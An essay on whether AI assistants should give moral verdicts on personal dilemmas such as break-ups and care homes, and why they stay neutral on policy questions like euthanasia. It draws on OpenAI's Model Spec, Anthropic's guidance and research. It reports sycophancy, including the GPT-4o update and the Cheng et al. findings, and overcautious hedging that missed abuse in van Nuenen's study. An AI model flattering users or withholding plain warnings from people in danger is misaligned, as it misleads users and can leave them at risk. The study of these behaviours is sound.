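# Personal moral advice and political neutrality in AI assistants

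## Personal dilemmas, public questions and reasons for holding back

People bring moral questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Someone whose father is dying may ask, "Should I help my father end his life?" The same person, or someone else, may ask, "Should assisted dying be legal?" Both questions concern the same act, and the answers to both depend partly on how much suffering matters, how far anyone can rely on a sick person's wish to die, and whether it is ever right to take a life. Yet people often expect an assistant to help with the first question, perhaps even to give advice, but not to say what the law should be. It isn't obvious that this difference is based on any principle.

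"Should I help my father end his life?" is a personal dilemma, a moral question about what the person asking should do in a decision that is theirs to make. "Should assisted dying be legal?" is a public policy question, about what the law or the state should require, allow or forbid for everyone. An answer to either may give a verdict, meaning that it says which option is right or better, or it may only describe the options. Reticence means holding back the verdict while still giving information and arguments. A reticent assistant can explain how the law works in Oregon and the Netherlands, what some disability-rights groups fear and how campaigners for legalisation reply, without saying who is right. Reticence differs from refusing to discuss the subject and from steering, which is moving a person towards one side of a question, openly or not. An assistant can steer without giving a verdict,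 for example by putting one side's best facts first.

A verdict on one of the two questions doesn't settle the other. Someone can hold that assisted dying should be legal and that this daughter should not help, because her father is depressed and treatment might lift the depression. Someone else can oppose legalisation for fear of abuse and still think that in this one family helping would be right. (Helping a parent to die is also a crime in many countries, which gives an assistant a reason for care that has nothing to do with disputed values.)

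Who decides a question is separate from whether the values involved are in dispute. Explaining the different treatment by saying that public questions are controversial and personal ones are not confuses these two properties. A question is contested when informed people disagree about it because they weigh values differently. If they disagree only about facts, such as how many lives a lower speed limit would save, the question may be hard, but it is not contested in this sense.

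| | Values largely shared | Values disputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person decides | "Should I own up to scratching my neighbour's car?" | "Should I move my mother into a care home so that I can keep my job?" |
| Everyone decides, through the law | "Should drunk driving be a crime?" | "Should the state tax large inheritances heavily?" |

Drunk driving is a matter of public policy, like inheritance tax, but an assistant would look foolish if it offered a balanced survey of views on drunk driving. The care home is a private matter, yet people from different families, religions and countries will give the daughter very different advice. The boundary between the columns is blurred, and questions can cross it over time, as smoking in restaurants has in many countries. Even so, whether a question is public is separate from whether people disagree about it. Both questions about assisted dying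 belong in the right-hand column and differ only in their row, so the dispute over values can't by itself explain why an assistant would advise on one and hold back on the other.

### Four ways to advise

Doctors have argued for decades about how far an adviser may go in guiding a decision. In 1992, Emanuel and Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* set out four models, which differ in what the doctor assumes about the patient's values. These are ideal types, and real doctors mix them. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* still describes the paper as influential.

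Emanuel and Emanuel applied all four models to one case. A 43-year-old woman, recently divorced and newly back at work, has a breast tumour that has not spread to the lymph nodes. Removing the lump and giving radiation offers her the same chance of survival as removing the breast. It was unclear at the time whether chemotherapy would also help her.

The informative doctor assumes that the patient knows her own values and lacks only facts. This doctor explains the options and their survival rates (about 80% of patients survive ten years with either operation, if radiation follows the smaller one), describes the conflicting studies on chemotherapy, and mentions a clinical trial the patient could join. This help is non-directive because it informs and clarifies without recommending a choice.

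The interpretive doctor assumes that the patient's values are half-formed and conflicting, and tries to put them into words. This doctor suggests that she wants to fight the cancer but also cares about a healthy self-image and time outside the hospital, and that radiation fits these values better than months of chemotherapy. The doctor then asks her whether this interpretation is fair.

A deliberative doctor goes further and argues about which health-related values the patient should hold. In the example, this doctor recommends the trial, partly because trial patients get excellent care and partly because the patient would be helping later patients as earlier volunteers helped her. This is directive advice, which tells the patient which option to take, though she can still refuse. A paternalistic doctor assumes that doctor and patient already share an objective standard of what is good for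 the patient, and selects the information that will win her consent. This doctor has already asked the radiation therapist to see her, and presses for chemotherapy too.

The doctors have the same medical facts but differ on chemotherapy. One makes no recommendation, one advises against it, one recommends a trial and one recommends chemotherapy. The interpretive doctor's advice against it is based on the patient's values, while the deliberative doctor's recommendation of a trial is based partly on the doctor's own.

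The scale carries over to moral dilemmas outside medicine. Here is how four advisers might answer the daughter who is wondering about a care home:

| Model | An answer to "Should I move my mother into a care home so that I can keep my job?" |
| --- | --- |
| Informative | "Here is what a care home and care at home would each cost, how long the waiting lists are, and what leave your employer may owe you. Ask me about any of it." |
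| Interpretive | "You keep coming back to your promise to her. It sounds like a promise not to abandon her, more than a promise about the house. A home ten minutes away, with visits most evenings, might keep it. Have I understood you?" |
| Deliberative | "I think you should move her. You owe her good care and your company, but I don't think you owe her your livelihood. Tell me if you see it differently." |
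| Paternalistic | "She needs a care home. These are the two best ones near you, and I've drafted the application." (The adviser never mentions care at home.) |

Emanuel and Emanuel favor the deliberative model. They object that doctors cannot make recommendations under the informative model, for fear of imposing on the patient, even though a large part of being a good doctor is turning facts and experience into advice for a particular patient. The informative model also assumes that patients have fixed values, when people are often unsure what they want, or want to want something else. The interpretive model avoids this assumption, but a hurried doctor may present personal values as the patient's, and a frightened patient may go along.

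Emanuel and Emanuel also list objections to their own choice: doctors have no privileged knowledge of how health ranks against other goods, a patient's advice would depend on which doctor she got, people go to doctors for treatment rather than moral discussion, and persuasion can become paternalism. They reply that persuading someone is different from imposing on them, and that patients already choose doctors partly for their values, as when a pregnant woman looks for an obstetrician who orders few tests.

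They allow exceptions. In an emergency, when waiting for consent could do irreversible harm, the paternalistic model is right. When doctor and patient meet only once, as in a walk-in centre, the informative model may be right, because the doctor has no chance to learn what the patient cares about. An AI assistant is in much the same position in its first conversation with a stranger, but less so once it has months of stored conversations with that person.

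Emanuel and Emanuel thought the deliberative model also suited lawyers, religious mentors and teachers. But they designed the scale for decisions that belong to the person being advised, and it fits public policy less well. An interpretive adviser could help someone see which law on assisted dying matches her values. She would then know how to vote, but this would leave open what the law should be for people who don't share those values.

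### Why hold back, and what it costs

One of several reasons developers and researchers give for reticence is fairness across political camps. Anthropic writes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it wants people across the political spectrum to find its assistant fair and trustworthy. Its standard is even-handedness, which means treating opposing political views with equal depth, quality and willingness to help. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) turns a similar idea into a test: as many people as possible on each side should say that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side should approve of it.

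Stray worries more about AI systems' influence on what people believe, which he thinks is inevitable, and he expects these systems to become the main way people learn about politics. A friend with views on euthanasia sways a few people, and other friends pull the other way, but an assistant with a leaning would push everyone in the same direction. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) put the number of people its systems interact with in the hundreds of millions, and AI assistants together now have more than a billion users.

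Another reason for holding back is respect for the person's own choice. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can raise that possibility, but it should not treat its guess about later regret as the sender's own decision.

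Another reason for holding back is that an assistant knows only what appears in the conversation. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". It has heard the daughter's account of her mother, but not the mother's own. Companies also want to protect their reputations. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. An assistant that took sides on abortion would antagonize some of its maker's customers and some legislators.

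The main drawback of reticence is that people who want candour get evasion. Someone who has thought about a decision for weeks and asks directly what the assistant thinks gets a list of perspectives she already knows. Emanuel and Emanuel observe that patients look down on doctors who are technically proficient but detached, and think the patients are right to do so. Anthropic has acknowledged the problem. *Claude's Constitution*, an outside summary of the company's constitution for its model, lists freedom from "epistemic cowardice" (giving vague answers to stay out of trouble) as part of honesty, and quotes Anthropic as treating over-caution as a risk just as real as harm. According to the news site The Decoder, one of the company's examples of a rule that can backfire is always recommending professional help when an emotional topic comes up.

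An assistant can also fail to be candid because it is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter the user. Such an assistant would tell the daughter that whatever she was already leaning towards sounds right. A reticent assistant wouldn't do that, but it still wouldn't give her a frank opinion.

### What developers publish, and how much of it can change

Developer guidance means the published documents and instructions in which a company says how its model should behave. The longest of these are called behaviour specifications. OpenAI has had its Model Spec since 2024 and announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude’s Constitution* (2026),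 which the company can supplement with narrower guidelines on matters such as medical advice. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct in September 2026, meant to guide its models from 2027.

OpenAI says it writes the Model Spec mainly for human readers and usually aims zero to three months ahead of what its models do. In October 2026 it admitted again that the models do not yet fully match the document. The Model Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wants but much weaker evidence of what a user will get.

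A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic uses the one for its own Claude app to ask for even-handedness on politics, and says that this makes a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to adopt Anthropic's political standards, as long as they follow its usage policy.

Training traits are applied earlier, while the company is still shaping the model. Anthropic writes short first-person descriptions of character, then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, to favour responses that match them more closely. One trait expresses a general willingness to offer opinions but makes an exception for controversial political and social topics such as abortion rights.

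Much of this guidance consists of defaults, which a model follows unless the user or the business deploying it asks for something else. A fixed rule applies whatever they ask. In OpenAI's examples, a model may not help a user make a bomb under any instruction, but it may roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse. OpenAI also ranks its defaults by how easily they can be overridden. Context alone can override the weakest, which it calls guidelines, so a model asked to talk like a realistic pirate may swear. Only an explicit instruction can override stronger defaults, such as objectivity. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that the model should not infer that a user wants a one-sided answer from what it thinks the user would like to hear.

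Under this scheme, neutrality about public policy is a default. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively, with firm limits only where people need protection. For example, a debating club could set up an assistant that always argues for legal euthanasia. It is less clear whether "What do you think?" counts as asking for a side. OpenAI uses worked examples to settle such points, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have such obvious answers that neither the model nor the reader can learn from them what to do in a hard case.

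## Whether to end a relationship

Whether to leave a partner is a very personal moral question. It may involve promises, children and years of shared life, but political parties don't campaign on it. If developers wanted reticence only to keep their assistants out of politics, an assistant could answer it. But OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) that ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer" when you ask whether to leave a boyfriend. OpenAI wanted the model to ask questions, go through the pros and cons, and leave the decision to the person. It called this "guiding—not deciding" and said that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon.

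OpenAI wants ChatGPT to hold back on public policy and also, for a different reason, on whether a user should end a relationship, which is the clearest private case. So assistants don't simply advise on private life and hold back on public policy.

### From flattery to a rule against verdicts

OpenAI had the opposite problem a few months earlier, when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, agree with users far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the episode as a case of a model breaking its developer's published rules, since OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. In the August post, OpenAI admitted that the model had sometimes said "what sounded nice instead of what was actually helpful", and that GPT-4o had at times missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company said it had changed how it used feedback and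 was working on measuring whether answers were useful in the long run, as well as whether people liked them at the time.

A sycophantic assistant may tell someone who writes an hour after a fight that it's time to leave, then tell the same person, writing more fondly a week later, that the relationship is worth saving. A rule against giving verdicts on whether to break up prevents this. It doesn't eliminate sycophancy, because an assistant can flatter someone at length without recommending anything.

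OpenAI (2025) includes a similar case in the 27 October edition of its Model Spec. A user who is no longer sure they like their boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. The approved answer begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks the user to think back to when things started to change. The forbidden answer is yes, on the grounds that "Just asking yourself that question indicates things are over". OpenAI notes that the approved answer supports "the user's autonomy in making big life decisions" and objects that the other answers the question for the user.

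OpenAI's break-up example is in a section called "Respect real-world ties", which is mainly about people who treat the assistant as a companion. OpenAI's concern there is that users will rely on ChatGPT for things that other people, or their own judgment, should supply. The example is not about political balance. The rule for questions such as the legality of euthanasia is in a different part of the document, under objectivity.

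The section has "root" authority, which makes it a fixed rule, whereas objectivity on public policy is only a default. Read literally, the Model Spec therefore makes ChatGPT's reticence about a boyfriend firmer than its reticence about euthanasia. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, because the section prohibits relationships with the assistant that crowd out human ones, and a frank opinion about a boyfriend doesn't obviously do that.

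OpenAI is also less strict with other personal questions. The model gently discourages a user who feels like cutting off all their friends, warning that talking to no one could make the loneliness worse. When a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy erotica with a spouse, it plainly answers yes. When someone asks about buying a particular company's shares, it answers that it can't give direct financial advice, and then that most people do better with broad index funds. All three answers favor one side, and two of them concern matters as private as a break-up. The break-up differs because it is a big decision and the right answer depends heavily on the person asking.

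The example leaves the hard cases open because the forbidden answer is so poor. The model concludes from the user's two short sentences that the relationship is over, which a sensible friend wouldn't do either. OpenAI doesn't show what the model should do after an hour-long conversation in which the user has described a partner who reads her messages and hides her car keys. Mowshowitz's complaint about the 2026 examples also applies to this older one.

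Since then OpenAI has put more emphasis on the user's own judgment. Human agency is one of the five values in the October 2026 Model Spec, and Newsroom America explains it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The German trade report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists new principles on helping users reach their own understanding and decisions. According to Newsroom America, these principles were introduced as defaults, which suggests that a person who plainly wants an opinion could ask for one. OpenAI also wants the model to help people reflect. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company writes that a user might come to see that the choice that seems harder now better serves "their deeper commitments". For someone thinking of ending a relationship, either leaving or staying could be the harder choice.

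OpenAI made two smaller changes that bear on the same problem. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which are common when people describe a quarrel they are still in ("he obviously never loved me"). On 29 October, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), it updated GPT-6 for people on its free and cheapest plans to cut overly flattering language, but left the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. Compliments are easier to remove than sycophancy, since a model can drop "What a thoughtful question" and still take the user's side against an absent partner.

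### What Reddit tells people to do, and what models tell them

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) examined how models respond to real relationship problems, using posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where strangers advise one another and vote on the replies. Van Nuenen collected posts from October 2025 to January 2026 and kept the 11,565 that had at least one substantial, well-liked reply. He gave the text of each post, without instructions, to four small, cheap models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek v3.2 and Mistral's Ministral 8B. He then compared their answers with the highest-voted reply to the post that met his criteria.

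He compared the replies by counting words and phrases. One count measured how far a reply gave the person permission to act. Phrases such as "you can leave" and "if he doesn't change, consider leaving" counted as action-oriented, while "you deserve better" and "that sounds really hard" counted as validating because they affirm the person without giving permission to act. Action-oriented language outnumbered validating language by about five to one in the Reddit replies, but validating language was ahead by about four to one in the models' answers. Most of the reversal came from the models' use of empathetic and validating phrases, at more than a hundred times the Reddit rate.

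Another measure, the leave ratio, is the number of leaving words in a reply ("break up", "divorce", "walk away") divided by the total number of leaving and staying words ("work on", "forgive", "couples therapy"). A reply with three leaving words and one staying word scores 0.75. Van Nuenen calculated the ratio for all the posts and again for 153 posts on which at least 70% of the qualifying comments used leaving language.

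| Adviser | Action-oriented to validating language | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-agreement posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top Reddit reply | 5 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.3 to 1 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.2 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.2 to 1 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

Van Nuenen reports that on the high-agreement posts, the models recommended leaving roughly half as often as humans did. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended it at about two-thirds of the human rate, and the other two models at about 40%. Many of these posts described abuse or threats to safety. Controlling behaviour accounted for 28% of the high-agreement posts, compared with 8% of the whole collection. Posts about infidelity and posts by people already considering a break-up made up another 20%.

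Individual examples show the difference between Reddit's advice and the models' more clearly than the ratios do. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and had started timing her trips to the grocery store. The top Reddit reply called this controlling behaviour, told her she was allowed to have friends, and ended "Start making an exit plan." GPT-4.1-nano's reply said it was understandable to feel frustrated and constrained, then suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. In another post, a partner tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top Reddit reply began "This is textbook abuse. Leave." A model responded by asking whether she had tried talking openly about how his behaviour made her feel.

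The models used terms for relationship problems, such as "red flag" and "gaslighting", about as often as the Reddit commenters did, which is why van Nuenen calls the pattern "recognition without authorization". He argues that the models limit directive advice no matter how clear the case is, and that safety training is the most plausible cause, though his study design can't rule out other explanations.

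Van Nuenen's claim about a fixed ceiling is stronger than his numbers support. Between the full collection and the high-agreement posts, the leave ratio rose by half for the Reddit replies and by between 40% and 70% for the models. The models' ratios stayed low, but they did respond to the case, and proportionally about as much as people's did. Van Nuenen also stresses that the gap between people and models widens as agreement among commenters rises. Part of that widening is built into his method, because he selected the high-agreement posts for the leaving language in their comments, and a top reply to such a post will nearly always contain some.

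Better evidence comes from 891 posts that he selected another way. All four models had put these posts into categories involving harm in a separate task, so a failure to recognise harm doesn't explain their caution. The models' leave ratio on these posts was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the top replies. The models' ratio was 0.28 on posts that none of them had put into a harm category, so recognising harm moved them only modestly towards "leave".

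The word counts are a crude measure. "You can't stay with him" contains a staying word, and "communicate" is also counted as one, so a model that suggests a conversation is scored as if it had argued for the relationship. To check the counts, two people compared 50 pairs of human and model replies. In all 20 pairs where both saw a clear difference in how strongly the replies favoured leaving, they agreed on which reply favoured it more. This supports the broad contrast but not the exact ratios.

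The comparison with Reddit also needs care because voters on r/relationship_advice reward blunt certainty. Van Nuenen says the forum's top replies are probably more extreme than what friends or family would say, and he uses them for comparison without recommending that models imitate them. The forum's users also agree most about stories they have seen many times, such as the controlling boyfriend or the cheating husband, which aren't always the most serious. A reader who thinks Reddit tells people to leave too often could take the same figures as evidence in the models' favor.

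He also didn't test any Anthropic models or any frontier models, the most capable available. Small models might hedge because they are weak, so he asked the four models to reply to 500 of the posts as forum commenters. The gap in leaving language shrank by 38% and the gap in hedging by 48%, so the models could be blunter than they were by default. But the gap in permission to act grew by 77%. In this test, DeepSeek told one man to dump his girlfriend, while GPT-4.1-nano still gave a sympathetic reply. OpenAI released GPT-4.1-nano in April 2025, before it announced the rule on break-ups, so the rule can't explain that model's caution, and the study can't show the rule's effect on ChatGPT.

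### What the advice does to people

Personal questions are a small share of what people ask AI assistants, but their number is large. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so 1.9% is more than 300 million. Anthropic reported the same year that 2.9% of conversations with Claude fell into a broader category that included interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling and companionship. AI use has grown since. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (Ayad and Mitra, 2026) cites an OpenAI study in which over half of respondents were more comfortable sharing some things with ChatGPT than with other people.

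*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) provided early evidence that such advice changes minds. The researchers asked an early version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers on both sides. They then gave 767 Americans one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which five people can be saved either by diverting a runaway trolley towards one person or by pushing a stranger in front of it. Each participant first read an answer from ChatGPT arguing for or against the sacrifice. Their judgments shifted towards the answer they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80% said they would have reached the same judgment without the advice.

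The experiment used a trolley problem about strangers, whereas someone who has lived with a partner for ten years has far more to weigh against a chatbot's opinion. Still, the result weakens the most natural defence of giving verdicts, that the person is free to ignore them, because people can't easily correct for an influence they don't notice.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared eleven models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, one of which had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who dealt with a sycophantic model were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. The effect wasn't confined to vulnerable or inexperienced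 users. The researchers measured intentions rather than later behavior, so the study doesn't show whether participants made fewer attempts to repair their conflicts.

Looking for a reason, Cheng and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's perspective significantly less often than the other answers did. Participants nonetheless rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. This is awkward for any developer that trains on users' approval, and it makes the GPT-4o episode look less like an isolated accident.

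However, giving a verdict is different from flattering the user. One man on r/relationship_advice complained that he would have to pay most of the cost of a house with his lower-earning girlfriend, and wondered whether to break up with her. The top reply told him that he should, because she deserved someone better and he sounded selfish. The model answer that van Nuenen compares with it gave no verdict but was more flattering. It thanked the man for sharing his feelings so openly and gave him a numbered list of things to consider.

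Models don't always hold back, either. With a model's help, Ayad and Mitra wrote 690 queries about low-stakes quarrels, each asking who was in the wrong. In their opening example, a man has fought with his sister-in-law about wearing a dirty T-shirt to a child's birthday party. They based the queries on posts that had divided Reddit users, so that there was no agreed answer. None of the four models they tested refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two of Meta's Llama models more often gave insights without a verdict. These figures are approximate because a second model labelled the responses, and its labels matched human ones 87% of the time. Ayad and Mitra worry mainly that such answers encourage people to treat the model as a human being with values of its own. The queries also gave only one side of each dispute, yet Gemini usually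 gave a verdict.

### Ruling on a quarrel and missing a danger

An assistant that advises on relationships can make two serious mistakes: judging someone it has heard about only from their partner, and failing to tell a person in danger to leave.

People describe quarrels in ways that favour themselves, often without meaning to, and the absent partner can't correct the record. Van Nuenen notes that Reddit commenters likewise can't know what a poster left out, whether the poster can afford to leave, or how their advice turned out. An assistant has most of the same limits, but it can ask questions in private for as long as the person likes, so OpenAI's preference for questions makes sense at the start of a conversation. If the person has answered twenty questions and still wants to know what the assistant thinks, missing information is no longer a strong reason to withhold an answer.

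Respect for autonomy is also a weaker argument against giving an opinion than it looks, because a frank opinion still leaves the decision to the person who has to live with it. Emanuel and Emanuel made the same point about doctors when they distinguished persuading a patient from imposing on one. The findings of Krügel and his co-authors are a reason for an assistant to give opinions carefully, explaining its reasoning and saying what it doesn't know about the relationship. They are also a reason to choose questions carefully, since a question can influence someone just as much. "What was different when you were happy?" favors staying, while "What would you tell a friend in your position?" often favors leaving.

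Non-directive help can stop being neutral when someone is in danger. People try couples counselling and a talk about boundaries while staying in a relationship, so the model that suggested them to the woman with the timed grocery trips was in effect advising her to stay for now. Advice to see the other side has the same problem. Phrases such as "understand his perspective" appeared ten times as often in GPT-4.1-nano's answers as in the Reddit replies, and 32 times as often in Ministral's. This is good advice after an ordinary row, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that sycophantic answers are harmful partly because they lack it. But for someone whose partner has spent years telling her that she overreacts, it repeats what she already hears at home. No single style of answer suits both people, so the assistant has to judge which situation is more likely.

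An assistant can do more harm by missing abuse than by wrongly suspecting it. If it tells a woman that her husband is controlling her by timing her shopping, and it is wrong, she has had an upsetting conversation and perhaps an unfair thought about him. If it sends a frightened woman home to talk about boundaries, she may get hurt. This difference justifies a low threshold for speaking plainly when someone describes threats, surveillance or isolation from friends. It doesn't justify answering every complaint with advice to leave, as Reddit users often do. Most of those hundreds of millions of messages surely come from people who are in no danger, and such advice would damage many ordinary relationships.

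An assistant can speak plainly without simply telling someone to leave. Violence often gets worse around a separation, which is why domestic-violence services help people plan their departure before they announce it. A good answer to the woman with the timed grocery trips might say that she is describing controlling behaviour, that she should think seriously about leaving if her account is accurate, and that she should speak to a specialist service before telling her partner anything. This advice is directive, but it is conditional because the assistant has heard only her side.

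OpenAI's stated reasons don't rule out such an answer. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI promised ChatGPT's users easy access to "trustworthy safety-critical information", and in the August post it set itself a test: if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured? If ChatGPT had replied "Only you can decide what's right for you" to a woman who described that husband, her father would not be reassured to learn of it.

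## Whether euthanasia should be legal

In euthanasia, a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, usually by injection, while in assisted suicide the patient takes the lethal drug. Dutch law permits both, Oregon permits only assisted suicide, and most countries permit neither. Whether to legalise euthanasia is a contested policy question, and few people who ask an assistant about it have to act on the answer soon. OpenAI chose "Should euthanasia be legal?" as its example of a question on which its models should not take a side.

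### OpenAI's rule on objectivity

The rule is in a section of the 2025 Model Spec called "Assume an objective point of view". There OpenAI sorts questions by kind and gives examples:

| Kind of question | OpenAI's example | What the model should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | "Is the Earth flat?" | Rely on evidence and stress the position with the strongest scientific support |
| Personal taste | "I like anchovy ice cream, what do you think about that?" | Chat about it and respect the person's taste |
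| Moral or ethical | "Should euthanasia be legal?" | Describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, generally without a stance |
| Fundamental violations of human rights | "Should slavery be legal?", "Is genocide justified?" | State clearly that these are wrong |

The questions about slavery and euthanasia are both about the law, so OpenAI isn't telling its models to avoid every question about laws. It also wants a plain answer wherever there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the approved answer is "Yes, of course they should!", and a reply that calls this a complex question breaks the rule. The rule applies even when the subject is politically charged. If a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, the approved answer is "Yes", although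 OpenAI recognises that it could offend some people.

But people disagree about which answers are easy. Some opponents of euthanasia think that a law permitting it violates the right to life. Some supporters think that forcing a dying person to keep suffering violates human rights. Both groups could argue that the question belongs in the bottom row of the table, with opposite answers. OpenAI avoids this argument by naming euthanasia as an example in the row above, but it gives no test for placing other disputed laws.

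OpenAI concedes that the principle may be controversial, since a model may stay neutral on things that some people find morally wrong, but says the goal of an assistant is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". That goal is a reason to hold back on contested questions, but it doesn't establish which questions are contested. In practice a model has to judge that largely by how much people disagree at the time, and an assistant built that way in 1800 would have given a balanced account of the arguments for and against slavery.

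A neutral answer requires more than leaving out the verdict. OpenAI also wants the model to avoid subjective terms, give the strongest arguments for each position, and give more attention to views that have wider acceptance and better evidence. How much attention each view on euthanasia gets therefore depends on whose acceptance counts. Polls in many Western countries find majorities for legalisation, but most governments forbid euthanasia and several large religions condemn it.

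Stray's standard, "maximum equal approval", avoids this problem because it ignores how many people are on each side. If 70% of a country favours legal euthanasia, OpenAI's wording suggests giving the majority's arguments more room, but an answer that pleased most supporters and few opponents would fail Stray's test. He thinks the concept of objectivity is too incoherent to be useful here. He also thinks accuracy isn't enough, because a model can deceive people using only true facts.

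OpenAI's own example on taxes shows how easily an answer can favor one side. A user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should be increased, and the approved answer gives each side a paragraph and reaches no verdict. But it states most of the benefits outright, for example that higher taxes can raise significant revenue for health care and education. It attributes most of the drawbacks to "opponents", who "suggest" that higher taxes "could" discourage investment. A conservative reader might feel that the answer favored raising taxes.

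### Asking the model what it believes

OpenAI lets users ask for one side of an argument, but it treats questions about the model's own opinion differently. The 2025 Model Spec gives two approved answers to "Do you believe in affirmative action?", and neither is a yes or a no. In one, the model replies that it has no opinions on the matter and offers to present varying perspectives. In the other, it replies that it believes the topic is complex, summarises each side in a sentence and asks what the user thinks.

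Pressing the model harder for an opinion doesn't help much. When a user insists that the model must pick a side or the user will be punished, OpenAI's approved reply is a joke in which the model flips an imaginary coin and lands on "YES". OpenAI also wants the model, when pressed like this, to remind users that its response doesn't necessarily reflect OpenAI's view, but the approved reply doesn't include this reminder.

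The model gives a much fuller answer when the user names a side. If someone writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", the model should argue for taxes, and OpenAI counts it as a violation to reply that everyone is entitled to an opinion. The model should even write an argument that Stalin was a good leader, while mentioning the millions of deaths. By the same rule, the model will help a user make the best case for legal euthanasia and then the best case against it, but the user has to decide which is better.

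Businesses can go further and have the model take a side. In another example, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks the same question as before, the approved answer begins "No" and argues against the policy, while the neutral reply counts as a violation. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction, so a visitor to a campaign group's website might mistake such an answer on euthanasia for the model's independent conclusion. OpenAI is stricter about ChatGPT, where it doesn't want third-party customisation to introduce biases or omissions that would make it harder for users to form informed opinions.

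The model shouldn't avoid the subject to stay neutral. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda", since silence implicitly endorses the status quo. In most countries the status quo is a ban on euthanasia, and an assistant that refused to discuss legalisation would leave people there with whatever they had already heard, including that euthanasia is a crime.

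### Moral questions that are not about the law

OpenAI's rule refers to "moral or ethical questions" in general, but its example is a question about a law, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the rule applies to personal dilemmas. Read literally, it does. "Should I move my mother into a care home so that I can keep my job?" is a moral question with no agreed answer, so ChatGPT should describe norms and perspectives without giving a view of its own. The exception for human rights supports this reading, because "Is genocide justified?" isn't a question about legislation either. But a reader could reasonably conclude from the examples on euthanasia, taxes and affirmative action that the rule applies only to political questions.

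The same section has an example about a more personal choice, in which a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. The approved answer gives the advantages of each, then suggests adoption for someone who wants to give a dog in need a home, and a breeder for someone who has specific needs, such as a hypoallergenic dog. The forbidden answer favours adoption because shelters are overcrowded and some breeders run puppy mills. OpenAI objects that its "overly moralistic tone" might put off people who have valid reasons to consider a breeder.

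So OpenAI applies the rule outside politics at least once. But the approved answer is more useful than a neutral survey because it connects each option to what the person might need. This resembles the approach of Emanuel and Emanuel's interpretive doctor, except that the model hasn't yet asked which description fits the person.

In another example, a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day. The approved answer begins "Absolutely!", and OpenAI comments that this answer respects personal choice. The forbidden answer treats the holiday as an occasion for critical reflection and activism. Independence Day is a more political subject than dogs, but the model still gives a plain answer.

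The two examples are consistent if the form of the question matters. The Independence Day user and the user in the erotica example both ask for permission, and OpenAI approves a yes to each. The dog owner asks which option is better, and OpenAI approves an answer that leaves the choice open. An assistant can more easily give permission without steering, because the user can still decide against the act. OpenAI doesn't state this distinction, and the distinction wouldn't help when people disagree about whether an act is permissible.

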